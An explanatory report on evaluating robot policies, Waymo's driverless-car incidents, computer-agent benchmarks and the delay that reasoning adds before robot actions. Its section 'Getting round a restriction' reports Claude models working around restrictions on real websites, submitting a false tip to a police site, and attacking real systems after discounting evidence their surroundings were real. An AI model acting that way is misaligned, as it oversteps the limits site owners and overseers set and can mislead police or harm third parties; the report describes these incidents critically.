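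The system that won a comparison had often failed the task too, but less badly than its rival. The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories, including picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No system fully completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category. MolmoAct2 led the VLAs in all six, with success rates between 6% and 13%.

MolmoAct2's lead calls for some caution. Several RoboColosseum researchers also developed MolmoAct2, and the MolmoAct2 project supplied the VLAs' training data for the SO-101 and the Bimanual-YAM. Hiding identities protects against favouritism during the trials, but it can't remove an advantage a model might have from data collected for it.

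Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty to 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so on the hardest tasks the robots rarely got past the beginning. The operators seem to have rated difficulty after watching the attempts, so a task might have looked harder because both robots had just failed at it. This would exaggerate the decline.

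### After 100 demonstrations

In a separate part of the study, the Fine-tune Track, the researchers gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. They did this for five tasks on each of four robots and then ran 25 trials per task. This track did not include the general-purpose models. The table gives average success rates.

| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
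|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (low-cost arm) | 82% | 78% | 59% | 40% | 37% |
| Franka (research arm) | 42% | 84% | 54% | 16% | 41% |
| Bimanual-YAM (two arms) | 20% | 94% | 50% | 75% | 30% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the Bimanual-YAM, π0.5 succeeded in at least 96% of trials on four of the five tasks, including sweeping tissues into a dustpan and taking a bowl out of a microwave. Other policies' success varied widely from task to task. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a pen holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in the holder in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer far enough. Two of the low averages for the Bimanual-YAM include tasks that operators stopped early for safety, and the remaining trials were counted as failures.

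The humanoid's tasks were longer. To put a plate in a rack, for example, it had to walk forward, pick up the plate, pass it to its other hand, turn round and put it in the rack. The policies' average progress on the five humanoid tasks was between 13% and 23%. Walking forward was the first scored step in four of these tasks and was worth 14% or 20% of the total, so much of this progress may have come from walking up to the table.

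The order of the policies changed with the robot. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The order also changed between the two parts of the study. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without demonstrations of the task and first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 went from second to last. Five policies are a small sample, and the two parts used different tasks and different starting versions of the models. But someone choosing a policy for a particular job would learn little from its general ranking.

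The scoring can also work against improvisation. Passing the plate from one hand to the other earned progress, so a humanoid that got the plate into the rack with one hand would have missed a step, though it would still have counted as a full success. The published scores for the Open Track also don't distinguish methods. A robot that moved a mug in an unusual way would get the same score as one that used the obvious way, so these results can't show how often robots improvise.

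### Why developers report higher figures

Physical Intelligence reported success rates mostly between 60% and 80% for π0.7 on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. The best systems in RoboColosseum reached at most 13% in any category. Both results can be accurate because the tests differed in at least five ways.

RoboColosseum tested π0.5, not the newer π0.7, which outperformed π0.5 in Physical Intelligence's own trials. Nobody has measured how much of that advantage would remain in an unfamiliar kitchen.

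Physical Intelligence picked its own test tasks, and some resembled its other work. RoboColosseum's operators could ask for anything that seemed feasible with the objects around them. But the policies completed only 30.7% of even the easiest group of tasks, so task difficulty can't easily explain the whole gap.

In some trials, π0.7 had help from coaching or generated subgoal images. RoboColosseum's models got one instruction from someone who had not practised writing instructions for them. Coaching doesn't explain π0.7's success on the short tasks, but its developers could choose the instructions.

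Developers mostly test on robots they know well, with cameras mounted as they were in the training data. RoboColosseum also standardised its robots, but it wheeled some of them around on trolleys and used them in varied light and clutter. The LIBERO-Plus results show how much moving the camera alone can affect performance.

**Scoring.** After fine-tuning, MolmoAct2 got a laptop lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only seven, so it scored 80% for progress and 28% for success. Comparing one study's progress score with another's success rate could therefore show a large gap between models that perform equally well.

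Preparation for the specific task probably matters most. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was the lowest-rated VLA when it had no demonstrations of the task, yet it succeeded in 84% of trials after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task from the test site. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the policy was trained on.

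Small samples add uncertainty. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, note that typical studies run fewer than 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions. If a robot succeeds in about 70% of 15 trials, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from the high 40s to about 90%. Testing only a few object positions can also miss the part of the table where the policy always fails. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 real trials on three tasks, varying the object's position, the height of the table and the camera. They also tested software that picks the most informative condition to try next. Within a budget of 100 trials, it typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing conditions at random.

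Several leading closed models are missing from RoboColosseum's first results, including π0.7, GEN-1.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2. Developers' figures and outside ones therefore cover different generations of models, and nobody can yet say how much of the gap between them comes from that difference. Developers could enter their models in blind trials without handing over the weights, because RoboColosseum can run a policy on a remote server.

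## Cars and computer agents in use

Even blind trials contain only the situations that an operator thinks to set up. Machines in daily use also meet situations that nobody planned, and their mistakes affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. But evidence from daily use is weaker in other ways. It has no control group, because nobody sends a second car with different software through the same junction at the same moment. Reporting is also incomplete, because many incidents become public only if someone complains, a regulator asks or the company chooses to disclose them.

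In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated a driverless Waymo car that had driven round a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Investigation* notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The agency inferred, partly from that mileage, that similar incidents had probably happened before without its knowledge.

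Public records have since described three kinds of incident with Waymo's cars in detail. These incidents aren't evidence for or against action tokens, because Waymo's descriptions of its software don't specify how the cars encode their actions. Waymo refers to "action sequences", and Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, labels one output of the system "text tokens" and another "driving actions". Separate software also checks each path, so a mistake may not come from the learned model.

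### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars have a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a human remote assistance team and waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

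The arrangement worked for several hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited, which added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so dividing 1,593 by the number of dark signals would not give a failure rate.

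*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars themselves, while the city documented at least four in which they had moved a driverless car. The agency believes its figures are too low, because staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork. It also finds the effects of the cars hard to separate from those of the power cut.

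Each car followed a cautious rule rather than improvising. In a trial with a single car, this behaviour would probably have been rated as good, since the car stopped, asked for remote help and drove on. Problems arose because many cars asked at once. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, argued that remote assistance needs a backup for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

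Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A person who had just passed three dark traffic signals would guess that the fourth was dark because of a power cut, but Waymo's fix supplies that context from outside the car.

### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

Drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus retracts the arm. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly but then drove on too early.

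The cause was an interaction between an older feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus, and the older feature then moved the car on. Waymo described the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and linked 12 traffic citations to it, but no collisions. Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which describes a decision and is not evidence that the car produced a reasoning trace.

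Making way for a bus is sensible when the bus is trying to get past, but here the car should have waited. It used an existing behaviour in the wrong situation rather than producing a new one. In November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise waiting for a school bus over making way.

On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason, this time after a reply from a remote agent. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs the incident from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

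The car's first response was right, and it asked about the fact that mattered. Asking for help made the outcome worse because the answer was wrong. The November fix did not cover this case because it changed how the car ranks its priorities.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. The five other vehicles in Austin show that people break this rule too. A fair comparison with Waymo's cars would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met and how many it passed.

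### Driving between the cones

The third kind of incident looks more like improvisation. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. If a lorry sheds its load just ahead, driving between two cones may be the best move available. These cars apparently made the same kind of move when staying out of the construction zone mattered more.

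Seven cars in one day are also unlikely to be a coincidence, but the recall covered one driving system, so the incidents are closer to repeated trials of a single policy than to seven independent drivers reaching the same conclusion. An error of judgement that would be limited to one human driver can appear across a whole fleet.

Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistance more ways to help. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

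On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It pointed out that the new incidents had come after the corrective action for the May ones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them. The company said the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

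An update can thus fix one version of a problem but leave a similar one. In simulation, fine-tuning on altered demonstrations likewise helped policies far more with some changes than with others. Construction zones can differ in their signs, cones, lighting and workers, and a test before release can include only some of the combinations.

### Crash rates and odd mistakes

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than these incidents suggest. In an analysis of 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo (2026) estimates that at least 841 people avoided crash injuries. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports the company's figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The article also describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged incidents, including cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic.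 Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

Both accounts could be accurate. A crash rate averages over all miles driven, most of them uneventful, so a car can do badly in construction zones and still crash less often than human drivers. A list of incidents has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every construction zone that a car handled well. Neither the rate nor the list measures how often the cars succeed in unfamiliar situations.

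Better data exist, but Waymo controls them. It reports its cars' long stops to the state but claims confidentiality for the details, so San Francisco can't check where the stops happened or how long they lasted. The city has asked the state to reject such claims. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) also argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its incidents.

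### Computer agents on unfamiliar tasks

Many developers test computer agents on *OSWorld*, a public benchmark that gives an agent a task on a real operating system and checks whether it succeeded. Since July 2025, the standard version has been OSWorld-Verified.

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks with at most 100 steps per task, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. It did this without a structured list of the elements on the screen and without writing code to carry out its actions. The highest score for any system was 90.2%, compared with a human baseline of 72.4% reported by gentic.news.

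The comparison has weaknesses because Claude Fable 5's result comes from a single run and the original benchmark had many faulty tasks. XLANG Lab, which developed the benchmark, dealt with more than 300 problems when it prepared the verified version. Some websites had changed since the researchers wrote the tasks, some instructions were ambiguous, and some of the automatic scoring was unreliable. Such faults can lower people's scores as well as agents'. Unreliable scoring matters particularly for improvisation, because a scoring program written for one method may reject a correct result that an agent reached another way.

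The tasks may also be fairly familiar to the agents. They have been public for well over a year, and the web has many instructions for common programs. A high score is good evidence that an agent can use a computer, but weaker evidence that it could figure out a program it had never encountered.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much harder. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 tasks from professional work that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has many checkpoints. As in the robot trials, a partial score measures average progress, and a stricter score counts only fully completed tasks.

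Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 46.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two models used different tools, so the gap doesn't show which model is better. Yutori, which sells computer agents, also lists its own model at 45.5%. When Yutori compiled the list in September, the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June, so these figures probably understate what the newest agents can do.

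### Getting round a restriction

In a benchmark task, the agent is supposed to reach the goal, but on a real website it may be right to give up. When Generalist AI blocked its robot's usual method by laying paper over a bowl, the robot did well to remove the paper. A website's restriction also blocks the usual route to a goal, but someone put it there on purpose.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that during its own tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

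This is unwanted improvisation. The model found another way to continue its task, as a resourceful robot would, but the people responsible for the website had not agreed to it. The methods may not have been new, since text on the web describes many ways around common restrictions. The model did not respond adequately to a limit it should have respected.

Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026). The criticism is fair even if the tip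 did no damage, because police can't discount false information in their files until they know about it, and a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person.

In an earlier group of incidents, which had a different cause, Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models carried out the kind of attack they had been asked for, but against the wrong targets. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

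Computer agents have one advantage for this kind of research: their actions and much of their input are text, so a developer can search hundreds of millions of records for a behaviour it missed at the time. But outsiders depend on the company to search and to publish what it finds, as with Waymo's data on stops.

### Browser, road and kitchen

Improvising is easier when a machine doesn't have to act quickly, can undo a failed attempt and can work from a description in words. A browser usually allows all three, so an agent can find a method by trial and error with little harm from mistakes. If the agent opens the wrong menu, it can close that menu and try the next one.

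These conditions can change from one click to the next. A "Submit" button looks much the same in a test as on a real police website, and the agent presses it just as quickly in both cases.

A self-driving car has to get its first attempt right. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that in physical AI "there is no click reboot or reload or refresh". A car can stop to gain time, but in San Francisco the stopped cars became obstacles, and stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. Words help with part of the problem. One line of text is enough to ask whether a bus has its signals on, and one line is enough to answer, but the speeds and gaps that determine whether it is safe to move between two cones are much harder to put into words in time.

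A kitchen lies between the two. If a robot arm fails to lift a carrot out of a jar, it can put the jar down and try something else, so it has more room to experiment than a car does, though it can still break the jar by tipping it too fast. Much of what the robot needs to know is hard to see or describe, such as how firmly the lid is stuck or whether the jar is starting to slip. When researchers gave GPT-6 Astra contact forces as numbers in text, it succeeded more often than with images from the same touch sensors. Better sensing, in a form the model can use, could therefore make improvisation easier without changing the model.

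## Reasoning before acting: gains and delay

A model can also prepare for an unfamiliar scene by reasoning before it acts. A reasoning trace is the text or other intermediate step that a model produces between an observation and an action. Ideally, a robot would work out that a jar is too deep for its gripper before reaching in, and would tip the jar instead. But a trace takes time to produce, and the scene may change in the meantime.

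### Between the image and the movement

Suppose a robot sees a carrot beside a plate and is told to "put carrot on plate". The table gives an illustrative reasoning trace of each main kind. Embodied chain-of-thought, which appears twice, is a training method from 2024.

| Kind of trace | What the model produces before the movement | Example of a system |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | "Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the plate, release it." | Embodied chain-of-thought |
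| Next subtask | "Pick up the carrot." | π0.7 |
| Image positions | "Gripper at (112, 87). Carrot between (140, 95) and (171, 118)." | Embodied chain-of-thought |
| Generated picture | The same scene a few seconds later, with the gripper closed around the carrot | π0.7 |
| Hidden reasoning | Text that the user doesn't see, in which the model might estimate how far away the carrot is | GPT-6 Astra |

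A picture can supply details that words leave out. Ai and colleagues point out that the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, but a picture of the next few seconds can show it.

### Embodied chain-of-thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to generate a reasoning trace before its actions. The trace contains a restatement of the task, a plan, the current subtask, a direction such as "move right", and finally the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects. Other AI models generated the training traces for an existing set of 60,000 demonstrations, so the policy needed no new robot data.

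Each policy then ran 314 trials on a real arm. Traces raised the success rate from 44% to 66% with the camera in a familiar position, and from 30% to 64% with it in a new one. A version that wrote only the plan and subtasks scored 48% in both positions, so a large part of the benefit depended on the parts of the trace that connect the plan to the image.

Reasoning helped most when the robot had to interpret the instruction. With the familiar camera position, success at putting "the edible object" in a bowl rose from 25% to 88%, but success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. The drop may be partly chance, since each policy seems, judging by the percentages, to have had only about ten trials. With the new camera position, the reasoning policy did slightly better on the mushroom task.

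### Gemini Robotics 1.5's thinking mode

Google DeepMind added reasoning at two levels in September 2025. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a person asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. A planning model checks the weather forecast and gives the VLA instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". Before the robot moves, the VLA generates more detailed thoughts, such as "move the gripper to the left". Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, describes a laundry-sorting robot that first determines that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one, and then that it should pick up the red sweater.

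The developers tested the VLA with thinking switched on and off, alternating between the two on the same robot. They report a "sizable improvement" in average progress on tasks with several steps, where breaking down an instruction is most likely to help. The comparison leaves out a model trained without thinking, which might do better than a thinking model with its thinking switched off.

### Learning to reason without writing it down

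Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations for why a written reasoning trace improves a robot's movements. Learning to write traces might give the model a better internal representation of the scene. Reading them during training might make the movements easier to learn. The extra tokens might also help by giving the network more computation for each action.

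The researchers randomly left out traces during training so the policy could also act without them. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing traces, compared with 90.8% for full embodied chain-of-thought. Showing an ordinary policy traces without training it to produce them raised its success rate by only 2.9 percentage points. Meaningless filler tokens lowered success by 3.8 points on average, which is evidence against the idea that traces help by giving the model more computation, at least for the small model they used. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to produce meaningful traces.

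On a real robot with more varied tasks, writing the trace before acting still helped. Without it, the policy more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The researchers suspect that LIBERO-90's traces vary so little that a model can memorise them.

In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in October. They trained three versions of the same kind of VLA. The first was trained without reasoning. The second wrote a reasoning trace, which its action expert then used. The third, TacitVLA, learned to write the same traces, but its action expert had no access to the current one. TacitVLA had the same delay as the version trained without reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent, except for driving, where it gives the simulator's overall score.

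| Test | No reasoning | Reasoning before acting | TacitVLA | Delay without and with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 147 and 495 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 147 and 495 ms |
| RMBench (4 memory tasks) | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | About 170 and 236–294 ms |
| RoboMME (all 16 tasks) | 46.5 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 127 and 220 ms, on counting tasks |
| Driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 127 and 269 ms |

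Reasoning made no difference on the original LIBERO tasks, where there was almost no room for improvement. On the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, it helped most when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose.

The whole gain on RMBench came from one task, pressing a button a given number of times. Success on it rose from 7.7% to over 73%, while results on the other three tasks changed by no more than about a point. On this benchmark, each trace also goes into a log that the model reads later, and the version without reasoning had no log, so the result shows the value of keeping a record as much as the value of reasoning. On RoboMME, only the four counting tasks had traces, and the average over all 16 tasks barely changed.

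### Reasoning in driving models

NVIDIA designed the explanations in *Alpamayo-R1* to improve driving, particularly in rare and dangerous situations, and to make the model's decisions easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues came close to checking this in their driving test. They trained their three versions on 3.8 million driving events with Alpamayo-style explanations, then ran each three times through 441 simulated scenes.

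Both versions trained on explanations scored about six points higher than the version without them. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to write the explanation is enough, but writing it before acting might still prevent some collisions. The car caused a collision in 6.9% of runs without reasoning, 6.7% with TacitVLA and 5.5% when the model wrote its explanation first. These differences could be due to chance, since the figure for the version without reasoning varied by 1.6 points between repetitions.

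In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto found that written reasoning can also worsen decisions. They compared driving models with the same architecture but different amounts of relevant training. They scored the models' choices of direction with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices. Reasoning before acting raised the least trained model's score from 63.7% to 68.9%, but it lowered the scores of the two better models, from 70.4% to 69.1% and from 73.5% to 72.1%.

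When the best model learned to choose a direction first and explain it afterwards, it scored 74.5%. Another model, which had learned both orders, scored 71.7% when it reasoned first and 74.0% when it acted first, with the same weights. A likely reason is that a model tends to follow what it has just written, so a mistake in the text can cause a mistake in the driving. More concise and better organised reasoning traces reduced the harm. With them, the best model scored 73.9% when it reasoned first, slightly more than without reasoning.

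The Li Auto team also trained OpenVLA on LIBERO-90. The model succeeded in 67.1% of trials when it reasoned first and 69.2% when it acted first, compared with a published 62.0% for a version without reasoning. In these studies, training on traces helped. The case for writing them before each action is weaker and probably depends on how varied the tasks are and how good the traces are. Lin and colleagues tested only short tasks, so their results don't rule out a benefit for long plans.

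### More reasoning from the same model

The results from Wu and colleagues are weak evidence that more reasoning helps more. When they raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to the highest setting, it had only four more successes in 60 trials, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the GPT-GEAR study, Zhou and colleagues had Astra write down estimates of the depth of objects before each movement. Success rose from 60% to 62.5%, or one more success in 40 trials, and the model used about 14% more tokens. The estimates were still off by a few centimetres.

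A policy can also do extra computation without writing text. *MPCoT* (2026) describes a policy that develops several internal lines of reasoning in parallel. The researchers can change the number and length of these lines without retraining. At the default setting, the policy completed 89.4% of simulated five-step sequences and took 38 milliseconds per decision. A version that wrote a short reasoning trace completed 88.4% and took 135 milliseconds. The comparison gives the internal method an advantage, because the researchers only prompted the other version to reason and did not train it on traces.

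### What the delay costs a moving machine

General-purpose models take far longer. Jedlicki and colleagues measured an average of 18.3 seconds per call to GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME. The median time for the server to generate a reply was about 14 seconds, but a tenth of replies took more than 33 seconds and the slowest took 77. An average episode had 9.5 calls, so the simulator spent nearly three minutes per episode waiting.

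In the GPT-GEAR study, RoboDojo episodes averaged 28.43 minutes, more than ten times as long as with one family of trained policies. That time included many replies, movements and repeated attempts. Some attempts on the real robot took about 20 minutes.

A simulator can pause while a model reasons, but a moving machine keeps travelling unless it stops. The table shows how far a cart moving at 0.5 metres a second, a slow walking pace, would travel during a single delay. The timings come from different computers and tasks, so they show the scale of the problem but don't provide a ranking. *VisualThink-VLA* (2026) compares embodied chain-of-thought with a faster method that picks out relevant parts of the image instead of writing text.

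| Delay | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| TacitVLA on LIBERO | 0.147 s | 7 cm |
| VisualThink-VLA | 0.367 s | 18 cm |
| Lu and colleagues' VLA, reasoning first, on LIBERO | 0.495 s | 25 cm |
| Embodied chain-of-thought in the VisualThink-VLA tests | 8.377 s | 4.2 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, average call on RoboMME | 18.3 s | 9.2 m |
| GPT-6 Astra, slowest reply on RoboMME | 77 s | 38.5 m |

Reasoning added 142 milliseconds in Lu and colleagues' driving test. Even in that time, the car in the earlier lane-change example would travel almost 3 metres.

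Waiting also makes some tasks impossible. In one RoboMME episode, a cube reached its target about every four seconds, and the robot had to press a button on the second arrival. Astra could attempt this because the cube stood still while the model reasoned. In the real world, the cube would have reached the target four or five times during an average call to the model.

The delay is long partly because a model generates text one token at a time. OpenVLA needs seven tokens per action, and embodied chain-of-thought raised this to 350. The delay also depends on hardware. Chen and colleagues ran the method at about one decision a second on a data-centre chip with optimised software, and at 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second on a consumer graphics card.

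### Writing less, and less often

The most direct remedy is to skip the trace when the robot acts, as TacitVLA does on tasks that need no memory. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) also moves all the reasoning into training, whether the trace is text or a predicted image. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) proposes reasoning only when a task looks complex, because reasoning at every step is wasteful on simple tasks.

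A model can also reuse a trace. When Zawalski and colleagues kept the higher-level parts fixed for five steps, the policy ran 24% faster with no drop in success rate in a small test. The driving model Alpamayo 1 originally wrote a separate explanation for each candidate path, so its delay grew in proportion to the number of paths. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a version that writes one explanation for all of them. This change and more efficient path generation together cut the delay by up to 69%.

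General-purpose models take less time when each decision covers more movement. When Ge and colleagues gave models tools that run a complete motion per call, the average episode fell from 13.8 to 9.4 minutes with GPT-6 Astra and from 17.4 to 13.4 minutes with Claude Opus 5.5, but only by about a minute with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the model normally gets no new view of the scene until the motion ends, so it can't react if, for example, a carrot slips halfway to the plate.

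### Reasoning while the robot moves

On tasks that need memory, TacitVLA chooses its action first and writes the log entry while the robot carries it out. The delay before the next action is then

T = T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_movement),

where T_action is the time needed to compute the action, T_reason the time needed to write the entry, and T_movement how long the current movement lasts. On RoboMME's counting tasks, these times are 127, 93 and 800 milliseconds. The entry is ready long before the movement ends, so the delay stays at 127 milliseconds. If the reasoning took 18.3 seconds, the robot would stand still for more than 17 seconds after each movement.

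Because the reasoning is so slow, something else has to control the robot in the meantime. In a fast-slow design, a slow planner chooses the subtask, and a faster policy handles the movement using new camera images. Gemini Robotics 1.5 and π0.7 divide the work this way. Zawalski and colleagues ran two copies of their policy at once, one updating the plan and the other acting on the latest version. This made the robot 40% faster but doubled the computing needed.

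The weakness of this design is that instructions can go out of date. If someone takes the carrot away while the planner is working, the fast policy receives images of an empty counter but still has the instruction to pick up the carrot. It can handle this only if its own training covers that situation.

Real-time chunking handles shorter delays by keeping the movement continuous from one action chunk to the next. In 240 milliseconds, the longest delay that π0.7's training covers, an arm running at 50 actions a second carries out 12 more actions from the old chunk. The arm might jerk if the new chunk didn't follow from those actions, so the model treats them as fixed and generates a continuation that fits them.

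However, the method can't cover a delay longer than the chunk. An 18.3-second wait would need 915 actions in reserve, but π0.7's chunks contain 50.

Google's newest planner is meant to work alongside a fast policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says that the model can reason about the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. It also claims "sub-second latency" and four times the execution speed of much larger models in a test of finding key moments in video. A separate VLA controls the movement, so these claims apply only to the planner, and they don't include a measured delay for a complete cycle from camera to motor.

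The announcement's figure of 0.96 seconds is the model's average error in identifying when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, rather than a delay in responding. At 30 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 29 millilitres to the cup. The model also placed a task's progress in the correct fifth only 57.4% of the time. A planner like this could respond quickly and still move on to the next step too early.

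### Better choices or new methods?

So far, reasoning has mainly helped robots choose among methods they already had. Zawalski and colleagues' robot got much better at recognising which object was edible, but it still picked it up in the ordinary way. On RMBench, the log helped the robot press a button the right number of times, but didn't help it find another way to press the button. The gain on LIBERO-Plus with unfamiliar starting poses is closer to a change in movement, though the usual reach and grasp still worked.

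An experiment by Zawalski and colleagues suggests that their robot often failed tasks it was able to do because its reasoning lacked the right information. On the hardest tasks, a person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT used the remark to correct the robot's reasoning trace. This raised the success rate from 32% to about 80%.

General-purpose models are a more promising source of new methods, because their reasoning isn't limited to a fixed list of headings. GPT-6 Astra may have used reasoning to decide to tip the cup it couldn't reach into, but it did so in only two of five trials, and nobody varied how long it reasoned. A useful experiment would repeat that task many times at each effort setting, with both deep and shallow cups. If longer reasoning helps the model find methods, the model should tip the deep cup more often at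 higher effort settings and still reach into the shallow one.

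## Safety when a policy reasons longer

A model that reasons for longer has more chance to detect that a pan is hot or that a box is too heavy for the arm. But its camera images get older while it reasons, and it may reach the goal in a way nobody wanted. The evidence is uneven, because researchers have tested models on hundreds of questions about danger, but reports of dangerous movements by real arms cover far fewer trials.

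### A person in the workspace

Suppose GPT-6 Astra controls a kitchen arm directly, and the latest images show an empty counter. The model takes 18.3 seconds to reply, its average on RoboMME. The arm stands still meanwhile, so someone could easily think it was switched off and reach across the counter for a cup. When the waypoint arrives, the path to it, which was clear in the images, runs through the person's forearm. The model can't correct the motion partway because the interface that Zhang and colleagues built sends the next images only after the motion has ended.

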